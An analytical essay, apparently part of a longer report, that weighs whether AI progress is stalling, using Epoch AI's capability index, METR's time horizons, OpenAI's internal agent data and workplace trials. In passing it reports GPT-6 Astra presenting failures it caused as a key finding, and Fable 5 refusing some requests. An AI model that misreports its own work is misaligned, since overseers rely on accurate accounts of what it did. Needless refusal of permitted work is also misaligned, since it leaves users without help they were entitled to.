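Steps this small are hard to measure. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, with 161 points against 160. Epoch AI's September table gives a 90% range of 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so it was far from certain which model was ahead. The table lists no further record that summer, so a chart viewed in late August would have shown nearly three months without progress, just before GPT-6 Astra raised the record by about 4.5 points.

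The index follows the best model available, usually at a high effort setting, but most people use something quicker. GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast version from May 2026, scored 143.6, while GPT-5.5 scored 158.7. The frontier had passed the Instant model's score by March 2025, so people who relied on quick answers were more than a year behind. The fast models also seem to have improved more slowly. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5.5 Instant, the gain was about 7.5 points a year, roughly half the frontier's pace. That is only one pair of models from one company, but it fits Brundage's point about people who follow the fast models.

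### Scores that move after the event

Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so a new model or benchmark can change the estimates for old ones. Ho and colleagues suspected that the estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks was too high, because few models had yet done well on them. Those estimates will change as stronger models take the benchmarks.

The revisions are usually small. Between the edition with data to December 2025 and the one from September 2026, GPT-4's score rose from 125.8 to 126.2 and o3's from 146.8 to 147.1. But when models are released close together, a small revision can change whether the newer one appears to be on pace. Just before GPT-5 came out, the leader was o3-pro, a more expensive version of o3 that OpenAI had released 58 days earlier. At 15 points a year, GPT-5 should have beaten it by 2.4 points. The earlier edition gave a margin of 1.3, about half of what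 was expected, and the September edition gave 2.5, almost exactly on pace, although the models themselves had not changed.

The same problem affects the latest scores. Epoch AI's page for Claude Opus 4.5 puts the best model at 173. The September trend line, extended to early December, gives 168.8, with a 90% band from 165 to 175, so the new record is about four points above the line but within the band. Some of that gap probably comes from revision, since the same page lists Opus 4.5 at 152 and the September edition had it at 150.0. Even if the new record is two points too high by the September scale, it is still above the line and shows no sign of a slowdown.

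The scores of frontier models have also become more uncertain. The 90% range was about three points wide for o3 and more than six for Fable 5. Many of the component tests are now saturated, and if benchmark builders fail to keep up with the models, the index will become less precise at the top and may flatten for lack of hard questions.

Developers' safety rules can add another kind of error. Fable 5 refuses some requests and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers counted the older model's answers, but fell significantly when they scored refusals as failures. Whether the drop is a loss of capability depends on whether capability means what the model can do or what a customer can get from it.

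### Objections to the index

A combined index is only as broad as its tests. Epoch AI tries to choose benchmarks that are varied, widely used and economically valuable, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The weights are also partly accidental, since a benchmark split into two similar halves would count twice without adding information about the models. Some scores come from developers, who may select flattering ones to publish, so Epoch AI adds its own tests and independent results to reduce this bias.

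The choice of tests can change the order of the leading models. Epoch AI's September ECI table puts Fable 5 less than a point ahead of Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports the opposite order on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines nine tests of economically useful tasks. The ECI gap is too small to mean much, so the two indices don't seriously conflict, but neither shows which model is better for a particular job. The September table has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, but Anthropic's own version of the index, listed by Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, includes it.

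The more serious worry is that the index could make uneven progress look general. Suppose it behaved like a simple average, with three quarters of its weight on mathematics and code. If models gained 18 points a year in those fields and only 2 everywhere else, the index would rise by 14 points a year, the same rate that Epoch AI finds. The close fit between predicted and actual scores counts against such an extreme split, since it shows that models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. But that evidence comes from the same collection of tests and can't cover work that nobody has turned into a benchmark. The index's figures are therefore compatible with the view that progress has stalled outside the fields where answers can be checked.

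Steady gains on the index also may not always bring steady gains in usefulness. If each new model doubles the odds of getting a task right, starting from even odds, the index rises in a straight line while the success rate goes from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94%, 97% and 98.5%. A company that wants rough drafts gets most of the benefit from the first few models, but one that has to check every answer until the success rate reaches 98% gets little from the first five improvements and a great deal from the sixth.

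The index does not measure some improvements, such as higher speed, lower prices or responses that better match what the user wants.

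## The length of tasks models can complete

METR, the research organisation whose task-length data Epoch AI used, reports capability in hours of skilled human work, which have an everyday meaning that points on a combined index lack. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's horizons have doubled more than twice a year since 2023, and people who reject the idea of a ceiling often cite them.

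### From human times to a horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people with suitable expertise, averaging the times of those who succeed. If nobody succeeds, METR estimates the time. Models then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and found that human time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. Models of early 2025 completed nearly all tasks that took a person under four minutes, but fewer than a tenth of those that took more than about four hours.

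For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, the same stretched S that describes scores on fixed tests, to its successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the results. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where P is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time and s describes how sharply success falls each time the length doubles. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve gives 80%. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on METR's readings of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

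The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from three minutes to 30 counts as much as going from 30 minutes to five hours, though it should probably count for less. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so models could cross that range with little extra ability. Beyond 30 minutes, each doubling was harder to achieve. If horizons have kept doubling at a steady pace since models passed 30 minutes, the underlying gains in ability have been larger than before.

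### Why a ten-hour horizon is not ten hours of unsupervised work

The ten hours are how long the task takes a person. A model may finish it much faster, and the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can safely run unattended. At a 50% horizon, the model also fails half the time. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, rightly objects that a graph with such a low bar doesn't address reliable performance. Even 80% is low for work that nobody checks. If a model has an 80% chance of completing each of eight independent tasks, it completes all eight only about 17% of the time.

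The human times also come from people who have the right general skills but may not know the particular field. Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A ten-hour task could therefore take an hour for the employee who would otherwise do it.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats METR's own list of differences from real work: a machine can score every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require using a scarce resource sparingly, and mistakes are rarely costly. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He is right that a horizon can't simply be converted into jobs, but the trend still has some value. If untidiness made every task harder by the same factor, it would lower all the horizons but leave their growth rate unchanged. The trend would mislead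 if untidiness mattered more as tasks got longer, which seems likely, since a month-long project usually involves more people and more changes of plan than an afternoon's repair.

Companies' own measurements suggest a large gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents, working unaided, had a 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours. Naam's readings for OpenAI and Google show 80% success only on tasks that are minutes long.

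### GPT-5 was close to the trend

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original suite of tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, which has more long tasks and fewer faulty ones. The table gives the 50% time horizons on the newer suite.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
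| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (range 5 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

(The readings up to Opus 4.5 predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.)

GPT-5's horizon was 1.77 times as long as o3's, or 0.82 of a doubling. The two models were released 113 days apart, which implies a doubling about every 137 days, compared with every 131 days in METR's trend since 2023. By this measure, GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend, although many people called it a disappointment. On the ECI, however, its gain over o3 was less than two thirds of what that index's trend implied.

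But the figures available in August 2025 came from the original suite, and they looked worse. They put o3 at 92 minutes and GPT-5 at 137. The change of suite also reversed the order of the next two steps:

| Step | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | 197 days | 137 days |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 101 days | 188 days |

Progress sped up after GPT-5 on the original suite but slowed down on the newer one. Neither result deserves much confidence, because each compares only two uncertain measurements. The longer record is steadier. The horizon grew about 60-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, doubling every 148 days. Across METR's full series since 2019, it doubled every 196 days on both versions of the suite, although METR reused its old measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning those models.

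Sceptics could have made a better case from the 80% horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% on the original suite but 27 minutes at 80%. o3's 80% horizon had been 20 minutes. Between April and November 2025, the record at 50% more than tripled, while the record at 80% grew by about a third. Models were finishing more long tasks but had not become much more reliable on short ones.

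The readings suggest that this didn't last. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, roughly nine times Opus 4.5's. Some of the increase may come from the change of task suite, but probably not most of it, since that change raised Opus 4.5's 50% reading by only about a tenth.

### How small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

A long task consists of many steps, and a model can ruin it with one bad step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues used this fact to explain how progress can look slow on short questions and fast on long tasks. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent and that it never recovers from an error. Its chance of completing n steps is p multiplied by itself n times. The run it completes half the time therefore has length

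n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If any error fails the task, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the model could complete tasks ten times as long, about 693 steps, with the same chance of success. On a test of single steps, this improvement would be less than one percentage point, so the test would look saturated, and a user who asked only one-step questions would hardly notice the change. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete, so a steady series of halvings produces the straight line on METR's logarithmic chart.

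Even a model with 99.9% accuracy per step can complete only short tasks with high reliability. It can complete 693 steps half the time, but only 223 steps at 80% reliability and 10 steps at 99%.

METR's measurements don't fit a constant failure rate very well. If models failed at a constant rate, the task length they complete 50% of the time would always be 3.1 times the length they complete 80% of the time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratio as roughly four, citing an earlier analysis of METR's data. On METR's original task suite, the ratio was 4.6 for o3, 5.5 for GPT-5 and nearly 11 for Claude Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 failed at a constant rate, it should have completed about 94% of 27-minute tasks, but METR's curve gives 80%.

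One likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Some short tasks contain a step the model can't do at all, and doing the other steps more reliably won't help. If 30% of the tasks in a field contained such a step, the model's success rate there could not exceed 70%, however short the tasks were. Later models would have the same limit until one of them could do that step.

Errors are also not independent. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when the text they were given included their own earlier mistakes. Making the models bigger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering helped. Margondai and colleagues describe a similar problem in Vending-Bench, a simulation of a small business. All the models in the original 2025 study had some runs in which they fell into a loop of failures and never recovered. Today's models are much stronger,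 so those results illustrate the mechanism better than they reflect current performance.

Assuming that models never recover from mistakes underestimates the length of tasks they can complete. A programming agent can run its code, see that it fails and fix it. If a model makes mistakes on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. Developers can therefore lengthen tasks tenfold without making individual steps more accurate, as long as the model gets feedback that reveals its mistakes. A compiler provides this within seconds, but it may take a year to find out that a research question was poorly chosen.

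ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tests agents on 134 tasks, from software engineering to formal proofs and games. Human experts had spent an average of 57 hours on each task. Agents worked on each for at least 12 hours and could repeatedly submit their work for a score or a diagnosis. They did better in one continuous run than in a series of fresh starts, so they were learning from earlier work in the run and not just benefiting from more attempts. Among frontier models released since September 2025, the speed of this learning doubled roughly every three months.

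On EdgeBench, the average score over time fitted an S-shaped curve that levels off at a different maximum for each model. This maximum limits what that model can achieve with more hours, but doesn't limit its successors. The fit is extremely close, but a fairly close fit was almost inevitable because the researchers plotted each agent's best score so far, which can't fall, and averaged over many tasks. They also chose tasks with rich feedback and plenty of room for improvement. EdgeBench is therefore good evidence that the length of a task is not in itself a barrier, but it provides no evidence about work in which feedback is scarce.

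### How METR ran out of long tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, completed some of the hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR could then say little about the upper limit of what the model could do.

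METR's estimate of 12 hours was double the record GPT-5.2 had set two months earlier, and it gave many people the impression that progress was accelerating. But the range ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The bottom of the range is below GPT-5.2's estimate, so the data were compatible with no gain. The top is 13 times the bottom, a difference of 3.7 doublings, which would take about 16 months at the pace METR has measured since 2023.

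The readings quickly become unstable, as a small example shows. Suppose a suite's longest tasks are 20 tasks of 16 hours each, and a model's curve is as steep as the one implied by GPT-5's two original readings. The model's 50% horizon is about 26 hours if it completes 12 of the 20 tasks and about 88 hours if it completes 16. Four more tasks more than triple the result, and both horizons are longer than any task the model attempted. A few faulty tasks or disputed passes could make the same difference.

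By June 2026 METR could no longer give a single dependable figure. It published three incompatible estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said they were not robust. It had already warned that it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its task suite. Once models outgrow a time-horizon suite, the estimates vary widely and can rise sharply, rather than flattening as scores do on a test with a maximum. The lack of a clear trend in mid-2026 was therefore not a plateau, nor did the very high readings before it prove a leap in ability.

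Marcus argued that the suite still had plenty of room if METR required 80% or 95% success. He was right about 80%, since even Mythos Preview's result at that level was well within the range of the tasks, but a usable result would be much harder to get at 95%. With 20 tasks of a given length, models with true success rates of 95% and 99% would both usually fail at most one, and a single faulty task could hide the difference between them.

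Writing harder tasks takes time, partly because METR must find people to spend days on each one. In March, Cotra (2026) doubted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her colleagues at METR could produce enough new software tasks to measure agents through the end of the year. By then, agents had built a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, though imperfectly. Either project would have taken a person working alone weeks or months.

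### The November update and the judgement tasks

METR published its new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also says in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

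The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Using Time Horizon 1.1, METR had found doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The new figure falls between the two, so it gives no sign of a slowdown, but it can't establish a speed-up either because the tasks have changed.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times could distort METR's time horizons. METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it may be based on a few successful attempts or on an estimate. Allowing for that uncertainty widened the horizons' ranges by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could multiply or divide them by 2.3. None of these adjustments changed the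 doubling time by more than 10%.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons because most of these errors affect every model in a similar way. If all the human times were half what they should be, correcting them would double both o3's and GPT-5's horizons without changing the ratio between them. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, but he couldn't test this without more data. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, recent models' horizons are understated, and the true pace of progress is faster than METR estimates.

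Models did much worse on METR's open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, one of GPT-5's critics, welcomed the new kind of task and wasn't surprised that models did poorly.

These failures fit the account of error recovery above. A developer who wants to train a model to design good evaluations has no automatic checker and must wait for experts to judge them. The blind votes and the business-school cases were earlier signs of slower progress outside software and mathematics.

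This evidence suggests that progress is slower on work that depends on judgement, but it doesn't show a ceiling. METR's results show that models are currently worse than people at these tasks, and only repeated measurements can show whether later models stay at that level. Counting useful designs can also miss improvement, since a model could go from hopeless to nearly acceptable and still score zero. How bad a zero is depends partly on how many first drafts by capable people the same researchers would have accepted.

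Another METR experiment, published in July 2026, does compare older and newer models on a research task. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had been competing to do for two years. Success was easy to measure, but the models had to choose which ideas to try, and each test cost money. The volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, so they had already found the easy improvements.

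METR let each model spend up to $10,000 per run and compared its gains with the cost of human work, which it very roughly estimated at $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, gained about 1% and 1.5%. The budget above which human work was better value was still at most about $3,300. The project's maintainer found many of the models' ideas unoriginal, though he judged about 70% of them usable in principle.

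## Performance on real work

Tests leave out much of what makes a job difficult, such as working out what the boss meant, finding the right files and deciding when the result is good enough. If models were improving only at tests, companies' records of everyday work should show no improvement while test scores rise. OpenAI has published the most detailed record of this kind, and it does show improvement.

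### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

In September 2026 OpenAI published data on the tasks its research staff give to coding agents, models that can write code, run it and keep working until they finish. An AI classifier judged whether each agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

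In the same post OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as able to carry out, "under human direction", well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The frequent interventions are consistent with that definition, but they show that the label is a poor guide to what an agent can finish alone.

In its November update on unaided work, OpenAI estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success nearly tripled on the shorter tasks and rose 3.6-fold on the longer ones. These results show continued progress, and because both rates are still far from 100%, the measure could also have shown a slowdown.

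Results vary widely around the average. The table combines OpenAI's own summary with two figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Type of task | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
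| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The bottom row doesn't fit well with the theory that models do best where a machine can check the answer, since agents failed three in four of these programming tasks. One likely reason is that code for a live service, unlike a self-contained exercise, has to fit a large existing system. The programming tasks may also have been longer than the monitoring tasks. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents also did better at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%).

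OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports. Such changes can also hide progress. Suppose a model succeeds at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and staff give it eight easy tasks for every two hard ones. Its overall success rate is 58%. The next model succeeds at 85% and 30%, so staff trust it with more hard tasks, six for every four easy ones. Its overall rate is 52%, even though it is better at both kinds of task.

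Success rates can also rise without any improvement in the model, and OpenAI's September data give some reason to suspect this. Between January and August, staff used agents much more for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two tasks at which agents now succeed most often. If monitoring grew from 10% to 30% of all tasks, while success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 30% for everything else, the overall rate would rise from 35% to 45%. Sorting tasks by length only partly solves this, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour programming job count in the same group. OpenAI could settle the matter by giving an old model and a new one the same sample of requests.

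Some evidence of usefulness doesn't depend on the classifier. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with technical problems reported falling attendance in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Staff also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to.

### Naam's 16 minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam draws a much less flattering conclusion from OpenAI's data. He starts with METR's 80% time horizon, which reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview. He estimates the horizons of later models using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. He then compares these estimates with the length of tasks that agents inside OpenAI and Google complete successfully 80% of the time.

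He puts that length at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google. Naam raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's data imply to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The index-based estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The gap exceeds 100-fold for the original *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. Naam concludes that such charts are badly misleading about what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing.

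His comparison makes the gap look larger than METR's measurements would. The nine-hour and six-hour figures are extrapolations to models METR had not measured. The four-hour figure for Mythos Preview, which came out half a year before the October data, is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

METR also doesn't time specialists, whereas OpenAI's estimates presumably reflect how long the work would take its own staff, who know their systems well. If specialists were ten times as fast as the people METR times, the most Naam allows for, his gaps would shrink to about 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold, which models would close in well under a year at METR's latest doubling time. Naam acknowledges the difference in expertise and correctly replies that his gaps are larger than tenfold, but that difference could still account for most of the discrepancy. If specialists were only twice as fast, though, a gap of 16-fold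 or more would remain.

Success also means different things in the two datasets. METR's public tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check. An OpenAI researcher may write two vague lines and expect the agent to know the rest, and if the agent stops to ask a sensible question, it may not be counted as having worked unaided.

For the question of a ceiling, his claim about growth matters more than the size of the gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so agents could be far behind the extrapolations and still be improving fast. Naam argues that they aren't, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. (Google has published data for only one period, so its growth is unknown.)

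OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The calculation below assigns every task its group's typical length, 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer, and draws the kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses through the two rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 51 minutes | About 2 hours 13 minutes |
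| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's trend but still fast. The 80% horizon barely moved, so whether the data support optimism or scepticism depends on the threshold used. METR's measurements diverged in the same way between April and November 2025, and then the 80% horizon caught up.

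The implied 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the success rates, because the calculation extends the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the shorter group. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper and the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16. Slightly worse performance on long tasks would have looked like a big gain in reliability. The exact match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. He had more data, because OpenAI charts success at several task lengths, and his adjusted figure doesn't measure quite the same thing as this unadjusted one.

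As with METR's tasks, agents may fail some requests however short they are, which would slow the growth of the 80% horizon. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Models would keep improving on long tasks while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam adjusted for this, but any such adjustment depends on a guess about how many requests were impossible, and the 80% result is very sensitive to that guess.

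An agent can be useful at success rates below 80%. Let h be the time a person needs to do a task, v the time to check the agent's attempt and p the chance that the attempt is good. Trying the agent first, and doing the work by hand if it fails, takes v + (1 − p)h on average. This saves time whenever v is less than p × h. For a three-hour task in March, when the success rate was 23%, a researcher would have saved time on average if checking took less than about 41 minutes. In October, at 46%, the limit was about 83 minutes. This calculation ignores the agent's cost and assumes that the researcher spots every failure. The second assumption is generous, since TechRadar's account of the November update warns that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct.

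In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) disputes the idea that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway loop, but he doesn't claim that AI has reached a ceiling. He expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology" and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Data from OpenAI and Google can't settle the question of runaway self-improvement for the whole industry. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR has estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as before.

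### When people mark the work

In *How close is AI to taking my job*, an essay on Epoch AI's website, a researcher there proposed periodically testing AI on tasks that people regularly do at work, and he began with his own job. The agents failed every task, although he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

Epoch AI then ran a larger trial, giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For each task, it wrote out the standards it applies to its staff as a list of requirements and graded the results against them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count that as a failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

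Models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style, but it produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read.

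A model that meets 65% of the requirements can't necessarily do 65% of the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. For instance, the agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

In November Epoch AI tested newer models on its staff's tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which had the highest ECI scores. This is strong evidence that a model can lead a benchmark index without meeting the standard expected of an employee. It is much weaker evidence about the pace of progress, since a model that went from meeting 65% of the requirements to meeting 95% would still have fallen short.

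Epoch AI's way of choosing tasks also hides some progress. Before publishing the October results, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the institute now partly automates that step. If it had kept the task, scored Fable 5.1 at 100% on it and weighted all 12 tasks equally, the model's average would have been about 68%, only three points higher. But if Epoch AI keeps removing each task that a model masters, the remaining tasks will always look unautomated.

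The Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance work, gives a clearer view of change over time. It consists of real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and a project counts as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects when the index came out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. GPT-5.5 later reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%.

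The results are poor in absolute terms, since Fable 5 failed more than four projects in five. But they are more than six times as good as the first record of 2.5%, in fields where a machine can't easily check the answer and where slow progress would be least surprising. Part of the improvement is due to the better supporting software that the Center for AI Safety gave the newer models. Many customers may not notice a sixfold gain from such a low starting point.

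Agents have done badly at open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment with the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers. The experimenters gave agents each paper's main research question, thousands of dollars for computation and six days. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

The agents had proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly dropped them because of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, many of which the human experts also raised later, the agents added caveats to their existing work. Both agents stopped with more than half of one budget unused, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

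Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, a lack of time or money can't explain these results, because the agents had enough of both to try something better and didn't. The experiment didn't compare generations of models, so it doesn't show whether newer ones would.

### Cheaper models and slow releases

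Customers' choices are also evidence, because people who pay for a better model presumably expect to benefit from it. In October 2026 The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reported that the most advanced models were becoming less attractive to developers who build software with them. This may not mean that the newest models are no longer much better.

A developer might reasonably choose a cheaper model even if the best ones were improving quickly. Suppose a hypothetical frontier model costs $1 per task and succeeds 98% of the time, while a smaller one costs 10 cents and succeeds 95% of the time. If fixing a failure costs $5, the average total per task is $1.10 with the frontier model and 35 cents with the smaller one. If fixing a failure costs $50, the frontier model is cheaper, at $2.00 against $2.60. As models improve, the smaller ones become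 good enough for more tasks, and customers stop paying for the best models to do those tasks.

People may switch to cheaper models because progress has made those models good enough for their work. The switch would suggest a ceiling only if people with the hardest tasks, or the most expensive failures, also stopped benefiting from new releases. Technical staff at OpenAI's business customers use frontier models more heavily, which is consistent with a market where some people need the best model and others already have one that is good enough.

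OpenAI's own researchers show the opposite trend from the developers. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024. They work for the company that makes the agents and don't pay the list price, and the trade-offs in the survey were hypothetical. But their tasks are hard, and their usage and answers suggest that they don't consider older models good enough.

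The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity far more than it increased software releases. This is strong evidence against measuring AI's usefulness in lines of code, but we can't infer from it whether the models have stopped improving.

The reason is that writing code is only part of producing software. If it takes up a share s of the work and AI makes it k times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, total output rises by a factor of

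1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding is 30% of a software team's work and AI triples the speed of coding, the team could release 25% more software. If AI made coding instantaneous, the team could release only 43% more, because it would still have to decide what to build, test it and get people to agree. Models could improve at coding for years with hardly any further effect on releases. For releases to rise much more, models would have to get better at the other 70% of the work, or companies would have to reorganise it.

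OpenAI expects the same problem in its laboratory, where the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and limited computing power may slow the rest. Its staff ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power than before.

OpenAI's agents worked about 11 times as long per researcher in October as in May. iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI notes that its models score higher on its own version, so this modest difference may not be real. Most of the period since August 2025 also came before the surge in agent use, and any models that October's agents helped to design may take months to appear.

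## Returns to training, and models the public has not seen

The measurements so far show how much models have improved, but not the resources each improvement required. The main theoretical argument for a ceiling is that each further gain from training takes far more computation than the last, so developers must eventually run short of chips, text or money.

### The arithmetic of scaling

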